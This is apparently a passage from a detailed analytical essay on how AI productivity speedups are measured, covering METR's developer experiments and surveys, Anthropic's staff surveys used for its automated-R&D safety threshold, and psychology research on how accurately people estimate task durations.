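METR's result is weaker evidence against self-reported baselines than it first seems. Most of the system papers in earlier sections compare an expert's estimate of the time without AI to a logged time with it. Applied to METR's data, the same method would compare 116 minutes with 135, for a ratio of 0.86, close to the 0.84 that the experiment found.

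The developers' answers after the experiment were much further off. If AI had cut their time by 20%, the issues that took 135 minutes with AI would have taken about 169 without it. The developers had forecast 116 minutes without AI, and the true figure was around 110, judging from the experiment. METR asked for an overall percentage, so the developers may not have had 169 minutes in mind. But the comparison suggests that it is better to ask experts in advance how many hours the work would take without AI than to ask them afterwards how much faster they were.

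Forecasts for individual issues were much further off than the average forecast. On the issues without AI, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Lijo reanalysed METR's public data and found that, after adjusting for the forecasts, the logarithms of these actual times had a standard deviation of 0.60. If the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of the issues took more than 1.8 times as long as predicted or less than 1/1.8 as long, and one in twenty missed by a factor of more than 3.2. Errors of this size have little effect on an average over 110 issues but a large effect on a ratio for a single task. *Effect of AI on programming productivity* (Reinhart, 2025) presents the data as a teaching exercise, with the forecast and actual minutes for every issue, so anyone can check the accuracy of the forecasts.

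These developers were also unusually well placed to predict how long their work would take. Their tasks were short, and they had chosen the tasks themselves and worked on the same code for years. A scientist who estimates how many days a simulation would take has fewer of these advantages, especially in an unfamiliar field.

### Two averages of the same times

METR's data support more than one estimate of the slowdown. The 19% figure comes from a regression that uses logarithms, so it compares geometric means and gives the same weight to a given percentage change on a short issue as on a long one. Lijo also compared total hours, which gives long issues more weight, and found that AI increased them by 24%.

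These averages can give quite different results. Suppose AI doubles the time for a one-hour task to two hours and halves the time for a ten-hour task to five. The geometric mean of the two changes is √(2 × 0.5) = 1, so by that measure AI makes no difference. But total time falls from 11 hours to 7, a saving of 36%. The total is needed to work out how many hours AI saves, while the geometric mean better describes its effect on a typical task. Lijo prefers total hours and argues that any headline figure should be labeled with the average used.

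Lijo attributes the gap between 19% and 24% in METR's data to the spread in task times. Times varied more when developers could use AI, and a few very long issues raise a total more than they raise a geometric mean. The gap doesn't seem to come from AI doing worse on long tasks.

Lijo also questions how certain the slowdown is. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%. Lijo recalculated it with a method meant for small numbers of participants, which leaves out one developer at a time to see how much the result changes. The new interval, −0.2% to +42%, just includes zero. For total hours, the same method gives +0.4% to +53%. In simulations with 16 workers, Lijo's method captured the true value 95% of the time, as it should, compared with 91% for a common alternative. The later version of *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports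 several other ways of calculating the interval.

AI may therefore have made almost no difference to these developers. But even then, the gap between felt and measured speed remains, because even Lijo's wider interval is far from the 20% saving that the developers reported.

### Why a single task has no measured speedup

Developers in METR's experiment did each issue only once, so the experiment gives an average effect but no speedup for any single issue. The averages also don't show how many issues AI helped on.

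For example, suppose two tasks done without AI took one hour and three hours, and two comparable tasks done with AI took two hours and four. On average, AI added an hour, but the recorded times don't show how often it helps. AI may turn one-hour tasks into two-hour tasks and three-hour tasks into four-hour tasks, in which case it never helps. It could also produce the same recorded times by turning one-hour tasks into four-hour tasks and three-hour tasks into two-hour tasks, in which case it helps half the time.

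Lijo calculated from METR's data that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the issues or as many as 82%. The true range is wider because these limits ignore sampling error. METR estimates that 75% of the developers were slower with AI, but the average for each developer is rough because each did only about 15 issues.

Yang's 480-fold figure is the median of 12 speedups, one for each problem, so it requires a time with AI and a time without AI for every problem. An experiment like METR's could not produce such a figure, because the same scientist can't set up a simulation by hand and then set it up again with AI as though it were new. Several scientists could do each problem with AI and several others without it, and their average times would give a ratio for that problem. That would take many more people than giving each problem to one scientist. Self-reported baselines are attractive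 partly because they supply the missing time when each problem is done only once.

Researchers who need only one overall ratio can avoid this difficulty by comparing the average times of the two groups. That ratio would measure something slightly different from Yang's median, and the two figures could differ a lot if the speedup varies from problem to problem.

### The late-2025 follow-up

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February with a warning that they are unreliable.

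| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Speedup ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first experiment | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals include zero. Lijo finds a time saving of 25% instead of 18% for the returning developers when the comparison uses total hours. The choice of average also mattered in the first experiment, where it made the slowdown look worse.

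METR believes these figures understate how much AI sped up developers in early 2026. The main reason is that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. The developers who stayed out are likely to be those who gain most from AI.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

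A few such tasks can make a big difference. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The average over all ten is 3.8 hours without AI and two with it, a speedup ratio of 1.9. If the developer leaves out the long task, the ratio falls to 1. The geometric mean is less sensitive, falling from 1.26 to 1, but it also misses the whole gain. The 20 hours in the developer's description are also a self-reported baseline, though.

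Task times also became harder to measure. Some developers worked on one task while an AI agent ran on another, and they told METR that they found it difficult to say how long each task had taken. If someone supervises three agents for an hour and finishes three tasks, each task took an hour of elapsed time but only 20 minutes of the person's attention. The speedup ratio could differ by a factor of three depending on which figure the developer reports.

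Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Some developers said the quality of their code differed between the two conditions, or that they wrote more tests and documentation in one than in the other. Some were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI is too low, and so is the estimated speedup.

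METR is considering several changes to its experiments. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing which ones to submit, though the tasks would be less like their normal work. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also reduce the problem of selective submission, but it would make recruitment even harder and the results less precise.

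In a later note, METR still says that accurate experiments of this kind are very difficult to run, and advises caution about surveys in which staff report two- to fourfold gains. METR proposes comparing what people and AI agents achieve for the same money, and tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two frequent contributors and used a language model to judge the effort behind past entries. Both methods suggested that a 1% improvement takes roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then found that agents were better value than people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,000, depending on the model. The human figure is again an estimate rather than a measured time. METR acknowledges that it could be far off, but argues that an error would probably not change the ranking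 of the AI models.

### Physicians, consultants and writers

Randomized experiments on other professional work have found similar speedup ratios. The table shows results Lijo collected from published experiments, most of which used tools from the GPT-4 generation or earlier.

| People and task | Change in time with AI | Speedup ratio | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers writing a small web server | −56% | 2.3 | No clear difference |
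| Writing tasks | −40% | 1.7 | Grades 18% higher |
| Consultants, tasks within the AI model's abilities | −25% | 1.3 | Scores 30–34% higher |
| Consultants, a task chosen to be too hard for the model | −18% to −30% | 1.2–1.4 | Wrong answers up by 14–25 percentage points |
| Physicians working through patient cases | 2 minutes longer per case | Below 1 | Reasoning scores 6.5% higher |

None of these tasks is research, but two are relevant to interpreting speedups in research. The physicians took longer but reasoned better, so a ratio of times shows a slowdown and misses the improvement in their reasoning. The same could happen with a scientist who uses AI to run extra checks on an analysis.

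The consultants given the harder task show the opposite problem. Without AI, they averaged 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting, they averaged 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The speedup ratio is 1.44, but the time per correct answer is almost the same, 44.6 minutes without AI and 43.7 with it. That comparison also assumes that someone spots the wrong answers without spending any time on it. According to Lijo, AI was worthwhile on this task only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to fix, and a wrong simulation could easily take longer.

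The task had looked like ordinary consulting work. Scientists may also be unable to tell in advance which problems are too hard for an AI system, so a trial of research tasks would need someone to check both groups' answers without knowing which ones involved AI.

The programmers' result is the largest but very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 21% to an 89% time saving, or ratios from about 1.3 to 9. Their task was small, self-contained and the same for everyone, and automatic tests showed whether the program worked. METR's developers worked on large projects with strict standards, and this difference probably explains much of the gap between the ratios of 2.3 and 0.84.

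### From small speedups to hundredfold claims

Developers in METR's study overstated their speedup by a factor of 1.5, which made a slowdown look like a gain because the true ratio was close to 1. The same error would reduce Yang's speedup from 480 to about 320, or from 152 to about 100 if the calculation assumes eight-hour days. Even the 152 figure would have to be overstated by a factor of about 15 to overturn the claim that Yang's system sets up simulations at least ten times faster, and nothing in METR's results suggests an error that large.

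But the factor of 1.5 may be the wrong one to apply. It describes how far developers misjudged the effect of a tool, while Yang took the time with the tool from the system's clock. The closer comparison is with the developers' forecasts of their time without AI, which were nearly right on average. Yang's experts had harder estimates to make, since their tasks took days and they had no elicitation protocol. Their estimates could be much less accurate, and an experiment on two-hour tasks can't show by how much.

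The kind of work also matters. Setting up a simulation often means writing new code from a description, whereas METR's developers were changing existing code they knew far better than the AI did. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* accepts that AI might substantially speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. Newman likewise thinks at least some reports of huge gains are true, because AI tools do best on small, well-defined projects that start from scratch. The slowdown in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how much the much better tools of late 2026 would speed up a scientist's first simulation.

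A very large speedup would also be much easier to confirm than a small one. Lijo calculates that METR's design could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% effect would take around 1,350 issues. Confirming a hundredfold speedup would take far fewer tasks. If scientific tasks varied as much as METR's issues did after adjusting for forecasts, eight tasks with AI and eight without would give the ratio to within about a factor of two. If they varied twice as much on a logarithmic scale, the same precision would take about 60 tasks in total.

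Doing the eight tasks by hand would cost about $29,000, at three working days per task and METR's original rate of $150 an hour. The harder part might be finding scientists willing to spend three days on something an AI system could set up in minutes.

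## Surveys of researchers' own speedup

Asking people how much AI speeds them up costs far less than timing them. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and paid about 70% of them an average of $200 each, or roughly $49,000 in total. The 24 expert attempts in the TasteVal trial cost more than four times as much. But survey respondents have to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI and decide which work to count.

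### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

The sample included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so the answers may come largely from people with a strong interest in AI. On average, respondents had been programming for 12 years and using AI agents to program for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

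To measure speed, METR asked respondents how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. Its three other questions were about value, which it defined as whatever the respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. They also estimated how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

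| Question | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Speed, around March 2026 | 3 |
| Value, around March 2026 (three questions) | 1.4–2 |
| Value in March 2025, looking back | 1.3 |
| Value in March 2027, forecast | 2.5 |

The last two rows use the wording of a value question whose median for March 2026 was 2. The typical respondent therefore reported working three times as fast but producing at most twice as much value. Using the speed figure instead of the value figures to estimate how much more research gets done would give an answer 1.5 to 2.1 times as high.

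### Why speed and value differ

Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data, which is nice to have but matters little to her project. In a 40-hour week, she spends 36 hours on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up and four on the dashboard, which would have taken 120 hours without AI. METR uses the same proportions in an example about an academic who makes a small website.

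| Basis of the comparison | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks she would have done without AI | 40 / 40 | 1 |
| The value of her week's work | (36 + 6) / 40 | 1.05 |
| The tasks she did with AI | (36 + 120) / 40 | 3.9 |

The middle row assumes that the dashboard is worth as much to her as six hours of ordinary work. Her choices imply a value between four and 120 hours, since she wouldn't have built it even with AI if it were worth less, and would have built it by hand if it were worth more. The ratio for value must therefore be between 1 and 3.9.

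METR (2026) shows that this order holds in general under some simplifying assumptions: the speedup on old tasks is at most the gain in value, which is at most the speedup on new tasks. METR's mathematical companion to that note defines the two speedups as

old tasks: Σ t⁰x⁰ / Σ t¹x⁰

new tasks: Σ t⁰x¹ / Σ t¹x¹

Here t⁰ and t¹ are the hours each kind of task takes without and with AI, and x⁰ and x¹ are the amounts of each task a person chooses to do without and with AI. Economists face the same problem when prices change, because the estimated effect on a household depends on whether they price the goods it bought before or the goods it buys now.

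The result holds only if people spend their time sensibly. If the researcher built the dashboard for fun and it was worth nothing to the project, she would produce 10% less value than before, even though her speedup on new tasks would still be 3.9.

A scientist might use Yang's system to set up a simulation that would otherwise take her three days. If she would never have spent three days on it, she gains less than three days of work.

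Researchers commonly use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when its most capable models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, such tasks made up 27% of the work they did with Claude. A small share of this work can dominate a respondent's answer about speedup.

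Records of people's work with AI don't remove the problem, because they cover only the tasks people chose to do with it. METR (2026) used Claude Code transcripts to estimate the time saved by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, which METR treats as a rough upper limit on the real productivity gain.

METR had expected many cases like the small website, so it was surprised that the gap between speed and value in its large survey wasn't wider. Perhaps people did less of this kind of work than METR thought. Or some respondents may have answered the value questions by thinking about hours, in which case even the value figures are too high.

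### Checking the answers

METR asked about value in three ways, partly to see whether people gave consistent answers. Two of the questions should give nearly the same result. Someone who says she would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say she would have produced about half the value last month without it. Answers to these two questions differed noticeably, though answers across all the value questions were moderately correlated.

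METR also expected the question about copies to give larger numbers than the question about months, because people sharing a job have to coordinate. Replacing one person's output may take more than two copies even if that person alone would need only two months. The answers didn't clearly show this difference.

To remove careless responses, METR gave each response points for anomalies and dropped those with more than five points. Anomalies included claiming to have used AI agents for longer than any AI models, or giving two answers about value that differed by a large factor. This removed only 10 of the 359 original responses, although about two thirds had at least one anomaly. The most common anomaly was a division of working time that added up to far more than 100%. A stricter or looser cut-off barely changes most of the results, but it can noticeably change the median for speed.

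Consistent answers can still be wrong. METR notes that the median estimate of 1.3 for March 2025 agrees with the speedup that developers perceived in its first experiment, which took place at about that time. But the measured ratio in that experiment was 0.84. The survey covers a wider range of people and work, so 1.3 could still be right for them, but the agreement shows only that the two groups had similar impressions.

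METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they corrected their estimates because they knew about the experiment. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. If knowing about one experiment can lower people's estimates, other people's estimates probably also depend on what they have heard about AI.

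Seven respondents gave answers of tenfold or more to at least two of the value questions, and METR read their responses in detail. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains, or at least that the far more valuable work wasn't visible from outside. Two others described achievements that didn't fit METR's impression of what AI agents can do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought the gain was better described as greater speed or output than as greater value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

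This is a weak test of the survey as a whole, because the most extreme answers in any survey are the most likely to be mistaken, and seven answers out of 349 hardly affect a median. But it shows the advantage of asking for examples as well as a number, since METR could check the examples.

METR also asked how much people would pay to keep their AI tools. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep them for that month, which is consistent with a substantial gain in productivity. METR considers this weak evidence. METR used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate salaries, and some people offered more than their whole estimated salary. Employers also get most of the benefit of an employee's extra work, so employees have little reason to pay its full value.

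Nobody has the data to calculate a general correction for overstatement. Surveys have usually found larger gains than experiments, but most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. METR knows of only one study that measured both perceived and actual gains in the same people, its own experiment with 16 developers.

### Staff surveys at Anthropic

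AI companies have a special reason to ask their staff about productivity. Better models could help to build still better ones, and progress could become too fast for safety work to keep up. In April 2026, Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold for this risk. A model would cross it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it greatly accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

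Anthropic has used surveys to judge both parts of the threshold. The productivity figures below come from different questions and different kinds of average, so they don't form a clean trend.

| Survey | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General staff survey, August 2025 | 132 | Productivity up 50%, a ratio of 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026, productivity | 16 | Mean ratio 2.5, range 1.3–8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026, ability to replace staff | 18 | One person said it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer |
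| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026, productivity | 130 | Geometric mean of about 4 |

With 16 people, one answer can change the mean a lot. If only one person gave the highest ratio for Opus 4.6, leaving that answer out would lower the mean from 2.5 to about 2.2. According to LessWrong user wunan, heavy users in an earlier Anthropic system card (a document published with a new model) reported a median ratio of 2 and a mean above 3, so a few very large answers must have raised the mean. The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview is a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of such answers.

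METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff members in its decision about Opus 4.6. Earlier models had already passed most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so the tests could no longer show that a model was safely below the threshold. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

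METR found that the answers could not rule this out. The most sceptical option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. The survey's introduction also told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the threshold, and the key question appeared under a label about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate the model's abilities.

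Five of the 16 chose a higher probability at first. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, but did not follow up with the people whose answers implied low risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) pointed out that one of the five had never given a direct answer and that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic pressed the five to change their minds, but following up on only one kind of answer can bias a result unintentionally. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating dangerous research.

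For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied less on the surveys. One of the 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but this time it didn't. It based its decision mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, who had talked to employees and watched how they used the model.

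### From a fourfold gain to the pace of progress

Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in staff productivity increased overall AI progress less than twofold. It argued that progress rose less than productivity because research also needs computing power to test ideas, and because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. It estimated that doubling progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed.

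Anthropic doesn't give the formula, but a simple one would make progress proportional to U^e, where U is the productivity ratio and e measures how strongly progress responds to it. If U must be about 40 for progress to double, e is about 0.19. A fourfold productivity gain then speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. If staff had overstated their gain and the true ratio was 2, the factor would be 1.14.

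With e set this low, errors in the survey make little difference to the conclusion, but an error in e could change it. If e were 0.5, a fourfold gain would be exactly enough to double progress. The staff survey therefore supports Anthropic's decision only if the estimate of e is roughly right.

Kwa estimated productivity without asking staff. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to its projects as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that each line is as useful as before and concludes from several economic models that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The assumption about usefulness is a large one, since an agent may write more lines than a person would to do the same job.

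In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff made several claims that it had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than it had first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

### Later decisions, up to November 2026

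Anthropic decided in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold either, reasoning that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers and was not causing a dramatic acceleration.

Much more evidence became available in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had extensive access to the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It examined staff surveys and data on models' performance, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

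That estimate comes from the models' benchmark scores over time, so it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about how long work would have taken without AI. But according to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Benchmarks also can't show why progress sped up. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If progress is twice as fast, AI alone would then make it about 1.8 times as fast.

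The range is wide enough that people can reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic decided in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026) objects to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate.

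These judgments still depend partly on accounts from a few insiders. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR based this mainly on one test of AI research and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

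The system card for Mythos 5.2 also contains an untimed baseline from outside AI research. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, experts used the model to write reports on two scientific scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. If they spent 16 hours and a working day is eight hours, the graders' estimate is 7.5 times as long as they took with it. However, no report on the virus scenario scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so part of those 15 days would go into plans that might not work.

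Comparing speedups across companies is harder. OpenAI's estimates of human time cover only the tasks its researchers give to coding agents and leave out the rest of their work. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a guess that Anthropic gets a larger speedup in engineering than OpenAI, and that OpenAI gets a substantially larger one than Google DeepMind. Using the same survey at all three companies would allow a better comparison.

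### The case for surveys and how to improve them

Surveys can cover kinds of work that nobody has built a test for, and a company can run one in a few days. They can also reach people who use unreleased models, which is why Redwood Research considers the views of employees, managers and leaders one of the best current ways to estimate how much AI speeds up an AI company's staff. Experiments, by contrast, may become more expensive as AI improves, because the tasks people must do without AI take relatively longer.

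METR mainly recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed and define the question carefully. It also suggests asking managers, or researchers who study productivity, about company-wide gains. Managers who decide how much to spend on AI have a reason to form a realistic view, although they may know less about how long individual tasks take.

For surveys about what a model can do, METR's review of the Opus 4.6 decision recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and an answer option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%. Companies could also let people give any percentage. The review also recommends that companies report how long each person had used the model and with what access, since someone who has tried it for an afternoon can hardly judge what three months of better tools would add.

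METR would also shorten its own survey, which many respondents found tiring. People who say what they would accept to give up AI for a month might actually lose access, with some probability, so that they have a reason to answer carefully. METR would also ask how much employers would accept to give up the AI tools, and how much people value other work tools.

It also hopes to survey the same people again. In March 2027, it could compare the gains they report with the 2.5-fold gain they predicted. A match wouldn't prove either figure right, but a large gap would show that their forecasts deserve little weight.

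## How far experts' time estimates miss

Surveys and self-reported baselines both rely on people being able to judge how long work takes. Researchers have compared people's time estimates with records for decades, but mostly for predictions of how long a task will take or memories of how long it took. A speedup claim requires an estimate of how long the task would have taken by another method, and there is usually no record to check that estimate against.

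Experts may not notice whether they are remembering how long a problem took or estimating how long it would take. A scientist who solved the problem last year will probably answer from memory, while one who never solved it has to imagine doing so, which is closer to a forecast. Yang's outside scientists judged the system against their own solutions, so most of them were probably remembering. The three researchers who reran the 12 development problems may have had no earlier solutions of their own to recall.

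### Forecasts

The *planning fallacy* is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, even though most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. Thirty-three handed them in before the records ended two semesters later. These students had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, or 1.6 times as long. They had also predicted how long they would take if everything went as badly as it could. Those predictions averaged 48.6 days, still about a week too short, and only about half the students finished by their own worst-case date.

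The predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77). But students also underestimated how long everyday tasks would take. They expected to finish a piece of coursework in 5.8 days and took 10.7, and for jobs like fixing a bicycle they expected 5.0 days and took 9.2. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same problem, cites evidence of underestimation in many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks.

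These experiments are only weak evidence that experts underestimate how long their own work takes and that published speedups are therefore, if anything, too low, because the students predicted dates and not hours of work. In another of the experiments, students had to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Without special instructions, they expected to finish it in 5.5 days and took 6.8. They spent nearly all of that time on other things, so the error shows how badly they predicted their week and is almost no evidence of whether they knew how long a tutorial takes.

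The error also changed direction when people judged someone else. Buehler and colleagues gave observers information about the same students, such as their plans or their past record with deadlines. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, which was 25% too long. An expert who estimates how long "a specialist" would need is, like the observers, predicting someone else's time.

Research on software projects is more relevant because it covers hours of work as well as dates. Jørgensen reports in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* that expert judgment is the most common way to estimate such projects. Moløkken and Jørgensen found in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* that 60–80% of projects exceed their estimated effort, their schedule or both, and that the average overrun is 30–40%. The consultancy Standish Group reported a much-quoted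 average overrun of 89%, which is far higher than other surveys found. An error of 30–40% would make little difference to a claim of a hundredfold speedup.

Even for software, whether estimates are too low or too high depends on the setting. InfoQ's *Software development effort estimation* reports that underestimation is typical when companies compete on price, but that in-house projects show no such tendency and sometimes show the opposite. A client who chooses the cheapest bid tends to choose a team that has underestimated the work. In a speedup paper, the incentive is to overestimate, because a longer human time makes the AI system look better. That doesn't show that authors or their experts exaggerate, but it is a good reason not to assume that their estimates err in the same direction as those for software contracts.

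### Memory for past work

People may underestimate how long a task will take partly because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were. Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, found similar errors in people's estimates of past and future tasks. Experience with the task and the delay before estimating affected both kinds of estimate in the same way. People did not underestimate how long the task would take when it was new to them.

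The error in time estimates also depends on the length of the task. *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2008) found that, for tasks of 1 to 15 minutes, people tended to overestimate those under two minutes and underestimate the longer ones, both in memory and in prediction. If that pattern held for work lasting days, experts would remember too few hours, and speedup ratios based on their memories would be too low. But three days is a long extrapolation from 15 minutes, and someone recalling a three-day job is probably counting calendar days rather than judging how long the work felt.

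Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, told students how long they had taken on a similar task before asking for a prediction, and the predictions improved. Asking people to remember is less effective. In the tutorial experiment, one group first recalled that they usually finish assignments about a day before the deadline, but still predicted they would finish too early. Another group also had to describe how they might come to finish this assignment at their usual time. Their predictions were right on average, at 7.0 days, but individual predictions still missed by 1.9 days, about the same as without the exercise. Removing a bias this way makes an average over many tasks more trustworthy but doesn't make any single estimate more accurate.

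### Estimated and timed tasks in AI evaluation

The closest test of self-reported baselines comes from METR's work on *time horizons*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. To calculate it, METR needs to know how long each of its 228 tasks takes a person. It timed people on some tasks and relied on estimates for others. A few tasks have both, with the estimate made first.

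From that overlap, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calculates that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. Timing a single attempt isn't much better, because people differ so much, and 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three. On a natural logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is 1.05 for estimates and 0.78 for single attempts. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, half of estimates are within a factor of two, and one in twenty misses by a factor of about eight or more.

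Given these figures, Yang's ratios seem surprisingly close together. The middle half of the 12 ratios runs from 360 to 660, a factor of 1.8. If the experts' errors were independent and as large as those in METR's estimates, the middle half should span a factor of about four, even if the true speedup were identical on every problem. With only 12 problems, chance could explain part of the difference. Yang's experts may also have been more accurate than METR's estimators, or they may have relied on a shared rule of thumb, such as "a problem like this takes a few days", which would make the ratios similar whether or not they were right.

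METR also tested time estimates that came with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems that annotators had expected to take under 15 minutes. The geometric mean is 32.9 minutes, compared with the 3.9 minutes METR had assigned to that category. Two problems in the one-to-four-hour category took 131.6 minutes on average, close to the assigned 120.

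Six problems are too few to establish a typical error. The annotators had also imagined an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, which the contractors had not done, so some of the gap comes from this difference in familiarity. On METR's own code, maintainers fixed one issue in 5 minutes, while a contractor needed 81. Over four issues, the contractors took between 5.5 and 18.6 times as long as the maintainers. Both groups' times were measured, so none of this difference is estimation error, yet it is larger than the errors in most estimates. The newcomer and the experienced users of the GEOS simulator differed in the same way.

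### Long tasks

The largest speedup claims involve jobs that take days, and there is little timed evidence for jobs that long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more have a timed baseline. METR suspects that the time estimates for most of its longest tasks are too high. When estimates contain a lot of random error, the largest ones are disproportionately likely to be too high. For the same reason, the 916-fold ratio that Yang reports for turbulent flow is less trustworthy than the median of 480.

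Timed baselines for long tasks have the opposite problem and can be too short. METR counts only successful attempts, and it paid people for at most eight hours. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a task that takes anywhere from 1 to 100 hours could therefore get almost the same baseline as one that takes from 1 to 10, because only the quick successes count. A smaller judgment call is METR's use of the geometric mean of people's times. Using the ordinary average instead would raise task lengths by about 25%, according to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026). Overall, though, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its task lengths are probably too long for an expert who does such work every day.

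The task contributor also describes how the length of their own task was estimated. Nobody had completed it under timed conditions, so the estimate depended mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the estimate was higher. The contributor trusts that the tester was honest but dislikes the incentive, and notes that METR's data lists 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard one.

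These errors have little effect on METR's main result, the growth rate of time horizons. The contributor dropped every estimated task and got nearly the same trend. METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, so a fourfold error in some of them barely changes the trend's slope. If every task length were three times too long, each model's time horizon would triple, but the doubling time would stay the same. The same error in an expert's time would make a speedup ratio three times too high.

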